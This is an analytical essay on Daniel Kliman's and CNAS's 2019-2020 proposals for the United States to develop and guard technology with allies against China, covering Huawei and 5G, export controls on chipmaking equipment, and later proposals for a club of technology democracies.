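# Daniel Kliman's case for an alliance of technology democracies against China

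## The dispute over Chinese technology and Kliman's proposals of 2019

In 2019 and early 2020 the American policy analyst Daniel Kliman argued that the United States could not hold its technological lead over China alone. He thought it needed its allies both to develop new technology and to keep that technology out of Chinese hands. At the time, Washington was trying, with uneven success, to persuade those allies to keep the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of their new mobile networks. Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues (2020) set out the full argument in March 2020 in *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base*, but several parts of it had appeared in texts from 2019, some by Kliman alone and some by a large group.

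Kliman worked at the Pentagon before directing the Asia-Pacific Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that now lists him as a former director. According to CNAS's profile page, *Dr. Daniel Kliman*, he was the Pentagon's Senior Advisor for Asia Integration and the principal Asia expert on the Third Offset, a plan of the mid-2010s to counter Chinese and Russian military gains with new technology. Before that, he worked at the German Marshall Fund, where he started a programme on Asian geopolitics for young leaders from the United States, Japan and other democracies. His book *Fateful Transitions* (2014) traces how democracies have dealt with rising powers since the eve of the First World War, and argues that they trust a rising power more readily when it is also a democracy.

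### Huawei and the new mobile networks

5G is the fifth generation of mobile network technology, which operators began to sell widely in 2019. It carries more data than 4G with less delay and connects many more devices at once, so governments expected factories, vehicles and power grids to depend on it. Every network has a core, the computers that identify users and route their traffic, and a radio access network, the masts and antennas that connect to phones. Huawei was the largest supplier of this equipment, and its main rivals were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. No American company sold a comparable range.

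American officials feared espionage and sabotage. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state collect intelligence, and CNAS's *Why the United States Needs a Digital Development Fund* (2019) argued that this duty, together with Chinese firms' weak attention to security, could compromise the networks of America's allies and make it harder for their forces to work with American ones. In *Rising to the China Challenge*, Ratner, Kliman and colleagues (2019) warned that Beijing could disrupt an ally's telecommunications at a moment of tension. Both texts cite British inspectors who had found serious flaws in Huawei's products. But the inspectors blamed poor engineering and did not trace the flaws to the Chinese state, and Huawei denied that it would spy for anyone. The public case therefore rested mostly on what Beijing might later order the company to do, and allies could accept the facts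 and still disagree about the risk.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The formal grounds were allegations that Huawei had breached sanctions on Iran and obstructed justice. CNAS complained that the US government then weakened the measure when it exempted some American suppliers and the White House hinted that the listing was a bargaining chip in trade talks with China.

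In August 2018 the Australian government barred 5G suppliers that might have to obey a foreign state. Its signals intelligence agency had concluded that 5G moves sensitive functions out of a network's core and towards the antennas, so confining Huawei to the edge would no longer protect the rest. Japan followed in December 2018 with government purchasing rules that excluded Huawei without naming it. It justified the rules by the risk that equipment might leak data or fail by design. The big Japanese operators adopted the same policy.

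British security officials rejected the Australian premise. They had examined Huawei's equipment for years, believed they could still isolate the core of the network, and did not want to depend on only two other suppliers. In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 percent of the radio network but none of the core, a decision it reversed that July. Germany hesitated because its operators already relied on Huawei and its carmakers depended on Chinese buyers. Angela Merkel's government preferred general security tests to a ban on one company, though some in her party objected.

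Ratner, Kliman and colleagues wanted Washington to put more pressure on Huawei and also offer an alternative. They proposed to stop foreign companies, including subsidiaries of American firms, from selling parts to Huawei for 5G networks, but to treat its phones and tablets more leniently. Their alternative was network virtualisation, which replaces a single maker's proprietary equipment with software running on generic hardware. That would let new firms into the market and draw on American strength in software. This was a longer-term plan, however, and operators choosing a supplier in 2019 had to buy equipment that was already on sale.

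### Why controls need other governments

Kliman's proposals draw on a few policy tools. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Investment screening lets a government review foreign purchases of companies for national security risks. Congress widened the American version in 2018. Technical standards are shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. Companies and governments negotiate them in bodies such as 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. A company whose patented method becomes part of a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it.

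Export controls are the tool that most obviously fails when one country uses it alone, because the buyer can turn to another seller. To address this problem during the Cold War, the Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. Its members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Communist bloc, and any member could veto another's request to export a listed item. Some companies still evaded these restrictions. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers.

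The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and two years later a larger group founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members, including Russia, maintain lists of weapons and of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). They agree on the lists by consensus, so a single objection keeps an item off. Each member then decides for itself what to license. Members tell one another about some of the licences they refuse, but none can stop another from making the sale. In 2019, therefore, the United States belonged to no body through which it could block a Dutch or Japanese sale to China, and had to persuade those governments to block it themselves.

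### The Digital Silk Road

Kliman thought the dispute over Huawei had narrowed Washington's view. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 June 2019, published by CNAS as *China's Power Play* (2019), he wrote that the United States had concentrated on keeping Chinese 5G out of a few allied countries and had only partly succeeded even there. Meanwhile, China was building much of the developing world's digital infrastructure.

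The testimony dealt with the Belt and Road, China's programme of financing construction abroad, which began in 2013 with ports, pipelines, railways and power plants. Kliman told the senators that by 2019 Beijing was giving priority to what it called the Digital Silk Road, which covered undersea cables, telecommunications equipment, data centres and research partnerships and involved at least a dozen large Chinese technology companies. China was building or running telecommunications systems in dozens of countries, including Kenya, Mexico, Nepal and Kyrgyzstan.

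He expected this to give China more influence over technical standards. The more networks Chinese companies build, the more easily their methods become the norm, and the foreign data they gather would help China's artificial intelligence industry. Ratner, Kliman and colleagues later reported that Chinese participants made 59 percent of the 2018 submissions on 5G security in 3GPP, compared with 23 percent from Europe and 10 percent from the United States. These figures count documents submitted, and American experts accused China of flooding the process, so the figures are better evidence of effort than of influence.

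Kliman's other charge was that China exported the means of repression. It combined surveillance cameras with facial recognition and censored the internet at home. He argued that it also supplied similar technology to other countries, along with the money and know-how to run it, and that this made repression cheaper for fragile dictatorships and more tempting for governments with weak democratic institutions. He also expected the recipients to side with Beijing on how the world should govern the internet. His only source here was *Power Play*, a report he had written in 2018 with Abigail Grace, and half of the testimony's thirty notes refer to it. The *Wall Street Journal* provided some outside support in August 2019, when it reported that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on political opponents. That is evidence of help to particular governments, but it does not settle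 whether Chinese equipment changes how a country governs itself or whether governments already inclined to spy simply buy it.

Allies had a modest place in Kliman's testimony. He called cooperation with them a bright spot in the American response but admitted that it had produced few joint projects. He asked Congress to encourage a common certificate for high-quality infrastructure, which would let developing countries compare a Chinese offer with others. He also asked for a new fund for digital projects and for congressional hearings on rejoining the Pacific trade agreement that the United States had left in 2017.

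### A Digital Development Fund

Kliman argued that the United States needed the fund to lower the price of alternatives to Chinese equipment. He held that poor countries often chose Chinese equipment because state support made it cheap, and that warnings about espionage would not sway a government with more urgent problems. The idea for the fund came from *Power Play*, and CNAS developed it in a short policy brief in October 2019.

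The fund would offer lines of credit, which companies could draw on as needed up to a set limit. CNAS favoured credit because it could support many projects and because Congress was unlikely to approve a large new sum. The loans would cover telecommunications equipment, online payments, smart cities and undersea cables. Intelligence, defence and diplomatic officials would help pick projects of strategic value, and borrowers would have to serve development aims such as women's empowerment.

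CNAS insisted on a standalone agency. It argued that digital projects would have to compete with everything else for attention inside the Export-Import Bank or the new Development Finance Corporation, which was about to take over American development lending. A separate agency would also be a visible answer to Beijing's claim that Washington had nothing to match the Belt and Road.

The fund would favour American companies. In fields such as 5G, however, where allied firms might have better technology, it could support them as members of a consortium with at least a limited corporate presence in the United States. Companies from countries that did not respect online privacy and free expression could not take part. An American agency could have lent money to help Ericsson or Nokia beat Huawei in Kenya, for example. This is a more practical form of alliance than a joint declaration, and it gives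 the ally's companies a reason to want it.

CNAS also warned against presenting its proposals as anti-China, because many developing countries did not want to offend Beijing. It advised Washington to talk instead about growth and each country's freedom to choose its own digital future. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the fund's design. Few finance ministries would have believed that the fund was not aimed at China when the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies helped select its projects and its founding document referred to competition with China throughout.

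The funding is an even weaker point. CNAS named no sum. Lending would still require money from Congress, because American budget law requires an appropriation for the expected cost of subsidised loans, and loans cheap enough to match Chinese prices would carry a real subsidy. Ratner, Kliman and colleagues again proposed a standalone agency in December 2019. Congress did not create one in the years that followed, and lending for digital projects abroad stayed with the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, the two agencies CNAS had advised against using.

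### What the report to Congress asked of allies

*Rising to the China Challenge* was a much larger project. In its defence law for 2019, Congress had ordered an independent assessment of American strategy in the Indo-Pacific, and CNAS responded with nearly a hundred recommendations. Thirteen people signed the whole report, with Kliman listed second, but they did not say who wrote which chapter. The technology chapter closely matches *The China Challenge* (2019), a CNAS commentary published the same month by Rasser, Rosenberg and Scharre, three of the thirteen. They probably had a large part in the chapter, and its proposals are not Kliman's alone.

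The chapter argues that the United States cannot act alone because China's large economy gives it economies of scale, and because American restrictions achieve little if Beijing can get the same technology from another advanced economy. Yet Ratner and colleagues wrote that any attempt to build an explicitly anti-China alliance in the region "will fail", since countries there see China as an economic opportunity and a permanent neighbour. They wanted coalitions on nearly every issue, each with its own purpose.

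Their most concrete request concerned the machines used to make computer chips. China imported most of its chips and wanted to make its own, but it needed foreign machines to do so. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the market for this equipment, and a single Dutch company made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest chips require. Ratner and colleagues proposed that Washington broadly restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China while negotiating matching controls with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They counted this among the most important steps for protecting the American lead in artificial intelligence. They wanted controls on the chips themselves to stay rare and narrow.

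They conceded that American toolmakers would lose Chinese revenue they might have spent on research, and wanted federal research money to help make up for the loss. They did not say who would compensate Dutch and Japanese companies for giving up the same sales.

They offered more on supply chains. A new chip factory cost $10 billion to $20 billion, which they thought made it too expensive to bring production home even with subsidies. Taiwan did over 70 percent of the manufacturing at factories that make chips solely for other companies. They suggested that allies share the cost of new factories through an international consortium, starting with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China supplied 80 percent of American imports of rare earths, the minerals used in electronics and missile guidance, and controlled at least 85 percent of the world's processing. They backed mining and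 processing these minerals in Australia and the United States.

Ratner and colleagues addressed their requests on standards mainly to Washington. They wanted American officials and companies to take a larger part in 3GPP and similar bodies, and they asked the government to exempt that work from export controls. Otherwise a rule meant to isolate Huawei could keep American engineers out of any meeting that Huawei attended. They asked allies to help write and spread norms for the use of artificial intelligence, building on the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had adopted in 2019. They also wanted talks with China, and took some encouragement from the similar principles that Chinese organisations had published.

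To coordinate these measures, they proposed a new grouping of advanced democracies, with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom at its core. That list omits Taiwan and India, as well as Singapore, whose help they wanted on export controls.

In a short paragraph headed "Forge an alliance innovation base", the chapter suggests that the Pentagon expand its small seed projects with foreign partners. It also suggests that the United States set up a "Freedom's Foundry", where American and allied entrepreneurs would develop technologies, and even start companies, to address particular security problems. Participating governments and private investors would provide the money. Three months later, Kliman and three co-authors expanded that paragraph into a full report.

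## Kliman's argument for developing and guarding technology with allies

*Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* came out at the end of March 2020 with Kliman as lead author. His co-authors were Ben FitzGerald, a former Pentagon acquisition official who had become an investor, and two CNAS researchers, Kristine Lee and Joshua Fitt. Kliman and colleagues use "alliance innovation base" to mean a community of the United States and its allies that develops and guards technology together. They complain that Washington treats these as separate jobs. One group of officials runs little-known joint research programmes, while another runs a widely reported effort to press allies to restrict exports and turn away Chinese investors.

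Kliman argues that the United States can match China's size only by working with allies, and that American controls on technology achieve little if allies keep selling it to China. He also argues that most allies will not tighten their own controls unless Washington gives them something in return.

### The evidence behind the report

The authors drew on nearly 40 off-the-record interviews with officials, military officers, investors, business people and academics. They studied Japan, Australia, Israel and Norway, and visited all but Australia. They chose countries that differ because they reasoned that a scheme able to accommodate all four could accommodate many more. Japan shared Washington's view of China. Australia was worried too, but its universities found Chinese research money hard to refuse. Norway's main concern was Russia. Israel was preoccupied with Iran and saw China as a business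 opportunity. In 2019 surveys the authors reprint, 85 percent of Japanese had an unfavourable view of China, compared with 25 percent of Israelis.

The inference would be easier to accept if the sample included the Netherlands, South Korea or Germany. The main proposal on export controls depends on Dutch consent, but the authors do not say what the Dutch government or Dutch companies would want in exchange.

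The authors disclose that the Japanese government paid for the report and the Norwegian government arranged the visit to Norway. They had sound reasons to give Japan the leading part in their plan, because it was the world's third-largest spender on research and already took a strong interest in protecting technology. They also warn that Japan is not typical. Still, they report that the Japanese government wanted new multilateral export controls against China in selected fields, and then recommend such controls. Since the interviews were off the record, outsiders cannot check whether Japanese companies wanted these controls as much as Japanese officials did.

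### Matching China's size

Kliman and colleagues list several ways China was catching up with the United States or pulling ahead. China had more than 800 million people online. In 2016 it produced 4.7 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with 569,000 in the United States, though the authors doubt the degrees are comparable. They expected China's research spending to pass America's before 2030. They conclude that deeper cooperation with allies is "the only way" for the United States to shift the balance back in its favor.

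Their headline figure needs correcting. They write that the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, together outspend China on research "by more than 250 percent". Taken literally, this means more than three and a half times as much. China spent $496 billion in 2017, the last year on their chart, according to National Science Foundation figures reported by Science & Enterprise (2020). Three and a half times that is about $1.7 trillion, but the chart stops at $1.4 trillion. They must have meant 250 percent *of* China's spending, or two and a half times as much.

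That total also includes the United States, which spent $549 billion. The other 35 members together spent about 1.4 times as much as China, and eight of them had no formal alliance with the United States.

The margin has since narrowed. According to the OECD (2026), its members spent $2.3 trillion in 2024, while the United States and China spent about $1 trillion each. The whole group spent about 2.2 times as much as China, and the group without the United States about 1.3 times as much. These figures are adjusted for what money buys in each country. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States. Statisticians generally prefer the adjusted figures, but the adjustment is based on the prices of ordinary goods and services, so it may misstate the cost of research.

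China's R&D spending is also growing faster than that of much of the alliance. It rose by 8.2 percent in 2025 to 3.93 trillion yuan, or 2.8 percent of China's economy, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). The European Union's spending grew by only 0.4 percent after inflation in 2024, although spending in Japan and South Korea grew by more than 5 percent each.

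Doctorate figures have moved the same way. Kliman and colleagues reported that China awarded 34,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2014 and the United States 40,000, and that America and its allies together had more than twice as many doctoral candidates as China. In *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*, Agarwal cites newer US National Science Board figures of about 53,000 doctorates in China in 2022 and 45,000 in the United States in 2023. So Kliman and colleagues were right that the United States would soon struggle to match China's numbers alone.

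Their figure for internet users is less reliable. They credit the United States and its allies with 1.5 billion active users and China with about 840 million. The first number comes from an OECD update on broadband, but the OECD's members had only about 1.3 billion inhabitants at the time. It is probably a count of subscriptions, and one person can have several. The allies would still lead on a proper count, but by a smaller margin.

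A larger problem with all these totals is that adding up national figures does not create a common pool. Companies carry out 73 percent of the research in OECD countries. They compete, duplicate one another's work and often want to sell the results in China. The authors concede a similar point about data, since privacy rules differ among allies.

"The only way" is also too strong. The authors themselves mention more public research money and an immigration system that attracts foreign talent, and they call this domestic path clear but politically difficult. Immigration adds to American scale without any agreement between governments. Foreign students earn 38 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering, and Agarwal reports that 68 percent of them are still in the country about ten years later.

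Kliman and colleagues argue that allies lead in particular fields where the United States is weak, such as 5G equipment. This is a better argument than the one from size, though they spend less time on it. Washington needs access to a few things that allied companies do well, and a modest agreement with one or two governments can provide that. It can benefit from Nokia, for example, without combining its research budget with Finland's.

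### Why one country's controls leak

The second step extends the 2019 argument about export controls to all technology protection, including investment screening and checks on research partnerships. Kliman and colleagues argue that when the United States tightens any of these measures without its allies, it bears the cost and protects very little.

They claim that Beijing had already shifted its attention to America's allies in response to tougher American rules. They cite the Chinese appliance maker Midea's purchase of a leading German robotics company and Hytera's takeover of a British maker of digital radios. They also cite a 2019 survey in which about 20 percent of European companies felt compelled to hand over technology to stay in the Chinese market. They add that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists to foreign universities since 2007, some of whom hid their military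 affiliation.

These cases show that allies were losing technology, but they are poor evidence of a *shift*. Both takeovers came before Congress strengthened American investment screening in 2018, and American regulators had cleared the German one in December 2016. The military scientists had been going abroad for a decade. China was probably collecting technology wherever it could, with or without new American rules.

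The economic logic does not depend on those cases, as the market for chipmaking equipment shows. American, Japanese and Dutch companies held 90 percent of that market. Suppose China buys $10 billion of these machines a year, with $4 billion coming from the United States, $3 billion from Japan, $2 billion from the Netherlands and $1 billion from everyone else. Only the combined 90 percent comes from the report, and the other numbers are invented.

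| Countries that stop selling | Sales lost | What the remaining sellers must do to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $4 billion | Raise their sales to China by two-thirds |
| United States and Japan | $7 billion | More than triple them |
| United States, Japan and the Netherlands | $9 billion | Increase them tenfold |

If the United States acts alone, Japanese and Dutch companies have a good chance of taking over American toolmakers' customers. China then still gets most of the machines it wants, perhaps after a delay, and the American companies lose $4 billion a year that would have paid for some of their research. If all three countries act, the remaining sellers are too small to replace their companies soon.

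The example assumes that one company's machine can replace another's, which is often untrue. A chip factory needs many kinds of machine, so a country that is the only source of one kind can hold up the whole factory, even with a small share of the market. Three countries with 90 percent of total sales could still fail to stop China from buying a simpler machine that many companies make. The 90 percent figure is therefore a good reason to talk to Tokyo and The Hague, but Washington cannot use it to determine which machines to restrict or how long the restrictions would work. Restrictions also give Chinese toolmakers a market without foreign competition, which could shorten the time they remain effective.

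China's place in the world economy makes it harder to develop and guard technology with allies than it was in the Cold War. *Can the US Practice Knowledge Statecraft Again?*, a review in The Diplomat, traced the report's reasoning to a theory that the United States beat the Soviet Union by sharing investment and innovation with Western Europe and Japan while keeping the results from Moscow. The Soviet economy, on this theory, could not keep up. The review pointed out that China has a huge domestic market and far more connections with the rest of the world. An ally that cuts off China may lose one of its largest customers, whereas the Soviet Union was a minor one.

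Kliman and colleagues thought allies also lacked basic information. American officials had warned them about Chinese ambitions, including through regular talks among 15 industrial nations, but had not told them exactly which technologies to withhold. Kliman and colleagues wanted Washington to share the Pentagon's own list. They also proposed a database of high-risk Chinese institutions and researchers for allied governments to use when reviewing university partnerships and visa applications. These proposals were among their easiest to carry out, and an ally could use the information without first agreeing to anything.

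### What allies would get in return

An ally that protects its technology soon loses exports, investment and research money, and it may provoke retaliation from China. Beijing boycotted Norwegian salmon for nearly seven years, for example, after the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. The benefits of protection come later, if at all, and other countries share them. Kliman and colleagues considered the lack of rewards the main weakness of existing American talks with allies, even where the two sides agreed about China.

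Pressure alone had some effect. In 2019, after American complaints about a Chinese company's role in Haifa's port, Israel decided to set up investment screening. But the new system did not cover Israel's commercial technology companies, Washington's main concern. That fits the authors' view that an ally under pressure will do the easier part of what Washington asks.

They set out five design principles:

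1. The structure should be flexible, with many small agreements between two or a few countries. Washington need not be at the centre of each, and an ally could join some without joining all.
2. Allies should receive economic benefits as they take specific steps, such as tightening export controls or checking research partnerships.
3. Joint projects should tackle narrow technical problems. Norway and Japan can both use better surveillance of the sea without agreeing on whether Russia or China is the greater danger.
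4. Governments should overcome their habit of buying from domestic companies, which the authors call a major obstacle. Cooperation would have to bring quick gains that many people could see.
5. Politicians, companies and the public should be involved from the start, since they will bear the costs.

The first and third principles are the most distinctive. They let a country such as Israel take part without declaring China an adversary, which a formal club might require.

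The most ambitious reward is an "ITAR Free Zone". The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern American exports of defence goods, services and knowledge, and they still apply after the technology has gone abroad. If a Norwegian company builds a controlled American part into a missile, it needs Washington's permission to sell the missile to Australia. Allied companies therefore keep their best technology out of joint projects, because they fear that an American modification will bring it under ITAR. The authors would drop the licences for allies that protect technology well enough, and let those allies pass items to one another. The Diplomat's reviewer thought this perhaps the most interesting proposal in the report. The authors admit that it would require "wrenching bureaucratic changes", and leave Washington to decide how much protection is enough.

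They also wanted to make it easier for trusted allies to invest in the United States. American rules already favoured "excepted" states, which in 2020 were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. But even their investors faced a security review if they sought control of an American company. The authors proposed a list of low-risk investors who could skip the review, and clear criteria for other allies to qualify.

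Bilateral innovation funds would pay for prototypes, small experimental projects and start-ups with both military and commercial uses. Much of the money would come from the allies. For example, Japan's agreement on supporting American troops was due to expire in March 2021, and the authors suggested putting a major part of any increase in Japan's payments into a joint fund. This is a shrewd way to make an American demand easier to accept, but the ally would not gain very much because it would be paying for the benefit itself.

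Two further proposals concern Japan. The US and Japanese governments would pool anonymised official data for their companies and researchers to use. They would also lead new export controls on chipmaking equipment, an idea carried over from the 2019 report to Congress. Kliman and colleagues added that Washington should agree on the controls with Tokyo first, because the Dutch would be more likely to follow both countries than the United States alone.

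Kliman and his co-authors wanted Congress to relax the Buy American Act of 1933, which favours domestic producers in government purchasing, for allies that protect technology. This reward would have mattered most, but they conceded that such a bill would "almost certainly fail" in the politics of 2020, and they left it out of their executive summary. They hoped that competition with China would eventually change minds in Congress.

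This concession seriously weakens the third step. The authors report that Japan wanted more sales in the United States, Australia wanted to become one of the world's ten largest arms exporters, and Norway's chief interest was a larger market for its weapons. An amendment might have helped less than the authors supposed, since the Pentagon already waived the act's preference for many defence goods from all four countries they studied. But in that case the main obstacles to allied sales lay elsewhere, and the report doesn't propose a way to remove them.

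The remaining rewards also go to the wrong companies. An ITAR waiver helps a Norwegian missile maker, but not a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that has lost its Chinese customers or an Australian university that has turned down a Chinese grant. Kliman and colleagues identified the right problem but did not solve it, since a government could accept the bargain for the sake of its relations with Washington but would still have to compensate the losers itself or overrule them.

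Allies also had to believe that the rewards would last. In a second part of the review, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Knowledge Statecraft* (2020), the reviewer objected that the authors had paid little attention to Donald Trump's effect on American credibility. Trade wars had damaged some of the relationships the plan relied on, and a later president could not remove the suspicion that American policy might swing again. The objection is serious because an ally that blocks a Chinese investment loses the money for good, while Washington can withdraw a waiver at any time.

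### Artificial intelligence and the hope for a technology alliance

The report says little about artificial intelligence. It mentions AI as one of several technologies that China was quick to turn into products, as a field for joint military prototypes, and as something that existing export control bodies might one day cover. Most specifically, the authors argued that large volumes of data give a country an advantage in machine learning, and that pooling Japanese and American government data would partly offset China's lead. But official records are a limited substitute for what Chinese companies learn from hundreds of millions of customers. The controls on chipmaking equipment probably mattered more for AI, because advanced models need advanced chips. Ratner, Kliman and colleagues had made that connection in 2019, but the March 2020 report does not repeat it.

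The authors discuss how to keep technology from China and how to build more of it with allies, but they do not address AI safety. They do not consider whether an AI system might behave in ways its makers did not intend, or whether allies should test such systems together.

Kliman and his co-authors end by comparing technology cooperation to American security policy in Asia, where small meetings, often of three countries, had grown into a wider network that allies increasingly ran without Washington. They hoped it would develop the same way and might become, for the United States and some allies, a proving ground for "a technology alliance". The note to that phrase cites *The China Challenge*, the December 2019 commentary by Rasser, Rosenberg and Scharre. Rasser was on the same panel when Kliman discussed alliances and technology at a Stanford seminar in June 2020. The announcement, CISAC's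 *Seizing the Moment* (2020), listed Rasser as lead researcher of a separate Technology Alliance Project. By then he was working on the standing group of democracies that Kliman and his co-authors had left for later.

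## Proposals for a formal club of democracies and the objections to them

Kliman and his co-authors left a technology alliance for later, but others proposed one within months. In May 2020 the British government suggested the D10, a group of ten democracies. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed the T-12 on 13 October, and Rasser's project at CNAS published its own plan, *Common Code*, eight days later. All three plans listed the countries that should belong.

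### The D10, the T-12 and *Common Code*

The D10 remained a rough proposal, and the British government never published a charter for it or a rule for making decisions. *The Times* of London reported that Britain wanted the G7 countries, Australia, India and South Korea to work together to find alternatives to Huawei's 5G equipment. One option was to channel investment into telecommunications companies in the ten countries, according to SecurityWeek's *Britain Pushing US to Form 5G Club of Nations*. A Downing Street spokesman confirmed only that Britain was talking to allies about bringing new suppliers into the market.

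The list of members was also odd for 5G, because it left out Finland and Sweden, the homes of Nokia and Ericsson. In November 2020 the minister Oliver Dowden announced a British strategy to diversify the 5G supply chain (Hansard, 2020). In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government still promised to seek to lead a coalition of like-minded partners, but it gave the next phase of the work to a British expert panel.

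Cohen ran Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, and Fontaine was the chief executive of CNAS. *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, their 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, proposed a group called the T-12, made up of twelve countries with strong technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy. Their model was the G7, which grew out of informal talks among four finance ministers in the White House library in 1973. The T-12's leaders or ministers would meet every year, often with business executives, and working groups would send them recommendations. Cohen and Fontaine wanted neither a treaty nor a large secretariat, and proposed no voting rule.

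The T-12 would start by sharing information about supply chains, the risks of Chinese 5G, intellectual property theft and AI safety. It would also write rules for facial recognition and coordinate investment to counter the Digital Silk Road. Later it might restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, finance a shared chip factory and agree on joint responses to cyberattacks. But controls on chipmaking equipment cannot work without the Dutch, and Cohen and Fontaine named the Netherlands only as a possible later member.

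*Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed of the three plans. It combined work by CNAS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo, and proposed ten member countries, plus the European Union without a vote. A small permanent secretariat would organise meetings, leaders would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter, and temporary working groups would supply expertise. Each country would have one vote and every decision would need consensus, at least at first. Once the group had matured, some members might start a project without the rest.

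Its first tasks would include:

- common export controls on chipmaking equipment
- a consortium to build chip factories in several member countries
- a shared database of Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology
- money for companies to send full delegations to standards bodies, and reforms to stop countries voting there as blocs
- joint norms for surveillance technology, starting with facial recognition
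- coordinated lending for digital infrastructure in poorer countries

The factory consortium partly fills a gap in Kliman's plan, which offered nothing to the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers that would lose Chinese customers. New factories in member countries would need the toolmakers' machines. Rasser and colleagues mention the consortium as one way to offset the cost of export controls, but they do not estimate how much of the lost revenue it would replace or say which governments would pay for it.

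They also claimed widespread support for a new approach, but their evidence is thin. They sent a survey to 643 experts and received 66 replies, 40 of them from the United States and only three from Asia and the Pacific. Of the 52 people who answered the question about a new grouping, 37 called it urgently needed and none said that existing channels were enough. People who choose to answer a survey about a technology alliance probably like the idea already, and few of them could commit a government to it.

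Eight countries appear on all three lists: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The lists differ in their other members.

| Proposal | Members besides those eight | How members would decide |
|---|---|---|
| D10 | India, Italy | Not specified |
| T-12 | Finland, India, Israel, Sweden | Informal meetings, with no voting rule |
| *Common Code* | Italy, the Netherlands, and the EU without a vote | Consensus, with one vote per country |

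The most revealing difference concerns India. Rasser and his co-authors considered inviting it as a founder but decided against it, because India has a tradition of non-alignment and Indian officials had shown little interest in informal conversations in March 2020. They still thought it a logical later member. The Atlantic Council's *From the G7 to a D10* (2021) reached a similar view. It reused the D10 name for a group with a much broader purpose, included the EU in place of India, and would admit India only if doubts about whether it was like-minded could be overcome.

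### How a club differs from Kliman's web

Kliman's alliance innovation base has no membership list. Norway could join a maritime surveillance project without joining any others, whereas a member of the *Common Code* group would help set policy on every subject the group took up. The difference is smaller in practice, because Rasser and his co-authors also wanted to work with outsiders on particular problems, such as Estonia on cyber security and Israel on robotics. They still wanted a core group that would agree before acting.

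That core could hinder agreement. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can settle controls on chipmaking equipment among themselves. In a club of ten that works by consensus, Italy could block the agreement although it has far less at stake. The three could go ahead outside the club, but then the club would have contributed little to a measure that its proponents ranked among the most urgent.

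The clubs start with democracies, whereas Kliman starts with America's allies, partly because most of the rewards he proposes, such as freedom from ITAR licences, are things Washington gives to military partners. Yet *Common Code* also requires "important defense and intelligence ties", and all nine countries it would group with the United States are American treaty allies. Israel and Sweden had no such treaty in 2020, but Kliman and colleagues counted both as de facto allies. Whether membership depends on democracy or alliance therefore matters mainly for India, which is a democracy but not an ally.

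India's history gives some support to Kliman's test. Miller argues in *India, the United States, and Democratic Values in the International Order* that American officials saw India as a natural ally for decades because it was a democracy, but that a close partnership became possible only after the Cold War, and that shared democracy did not drive it.

The people who proposed the web and the clubs knew one another's work well. Rasser and Anja Manuel, a former State Department official who had called for a "Tech 10" in 2019, each reviewed a full draft of Kliman's report. Kristine Lee, one of Kliman's co-authors, later commented on the draft of *Common Code*. Fontaine and Rasser had signed the 2019 report to Congress with Kliman. None of this shows that Kliman endorsed the D10, the T-12 or *Common Code*.

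### The countries left out

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, questioned these plans soon after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, he argued that a club of ten or twelve mostly Western countries would exclude the "swing states" of digital politics, such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil. Those countries will help or hinder China's rise in their own regions, so a club without them would have little presence where the contest takes place. He suggested a broader, less formal coalition.

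As a partial answer, Cohen and Fontaine proposed expanding the T-12 to about twenty members within five years, and named Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as candidates. They also suggested a joint fund to help developing countries buy trusted 5G equipment. A government that buys from Huawei because its equipment is cheap would probably care more about the fund than about membership.

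How much the exclusion matters also depends on the task. Kenya and Indonesia do not make advanced chipmaking equipment, so their absence does not weaken export controls on it, but it greatly weakens any effort to set worldwide norms for surveillance. A norm that binds only ten rich democracies leaves out most of the governments its drafters worry about. *Common Code* lists both denying technology to China and spreading democratic norms among its priorities. Feldstein argued that one small club would struggle to do both, because the first needs close security partners and the second should put diplomacy first.

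Each agreement in Kliman's web has its own purpose, so the complaint about purpose does not apply to it. The complaint about swing states still does, because an alliance innovation base offers Kenya nothing, unlike the lending fund Kliman proposed in 2019, which did not require borrowers to join anything.

### Disagreements among the members

Feldstein also doubted that the members could agree. The EU was preparing rules for online platforms and AI that could cost American companies a lot of money, and Europeans and Americans disagreed about privacy and about regulation in general. He thought democracies coordinated within separate blocs, but that the blocs were far apart. He added that EU governments had handed many of their powers over digital policy to Brussels, so picking two or three European countries for a club would reflect a misunderstanding of how Europe works.

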